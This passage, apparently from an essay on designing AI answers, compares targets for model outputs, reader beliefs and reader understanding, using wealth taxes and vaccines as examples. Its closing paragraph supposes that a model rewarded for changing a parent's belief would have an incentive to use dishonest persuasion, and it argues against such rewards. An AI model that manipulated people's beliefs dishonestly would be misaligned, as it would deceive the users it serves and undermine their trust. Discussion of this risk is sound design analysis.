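| Target | Should taxes on the wealthy rise? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Both cases at their strongest, with the support for each factual claim | A clear "no" and the evidence, without equal space for the supposed link |
| Belief | Readers' revenue forecasts come close to specialists' forecasts, with no standard for fairness | Readers become nearly certain that there is no link |
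| Tested rule for the text | The order and wording that give readers the most even grasp of both cases | The wording that best conveys what the evidence shows |
| Understanding | Readers can explain each side's reasons in terms it would accept | Readers can say what the studies found |
| Open check | An offer to test the user on the less convincing side | An offer to discuss the user's particular doubts |

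On taxes, a target for readers' beliefs adds little to a target for their understanding. Someone who knows roughly what the tax would raise, and can explain both cases, has learned what they can from an answer. Any remaining disagreement is about what the government should value, which a developer should not settle.

A parent may read an answer about vaccines, explain the studies correctly, and still believe in the link. The answer has then met a target for understanding but not one for belief, and the child may go unvaccinated. This is the strongest case for a belief target, because the truth is known and the mistake could do serious harm. But the honest ways to change this parent's mind are the ones a good answer would use anyway, such as finding out what the doubt is and offering better evidence about it. If those fail, a model judged on its text can stop there, while a model rewarded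 for the parent's belief still has an incentive to try dishonest ones.
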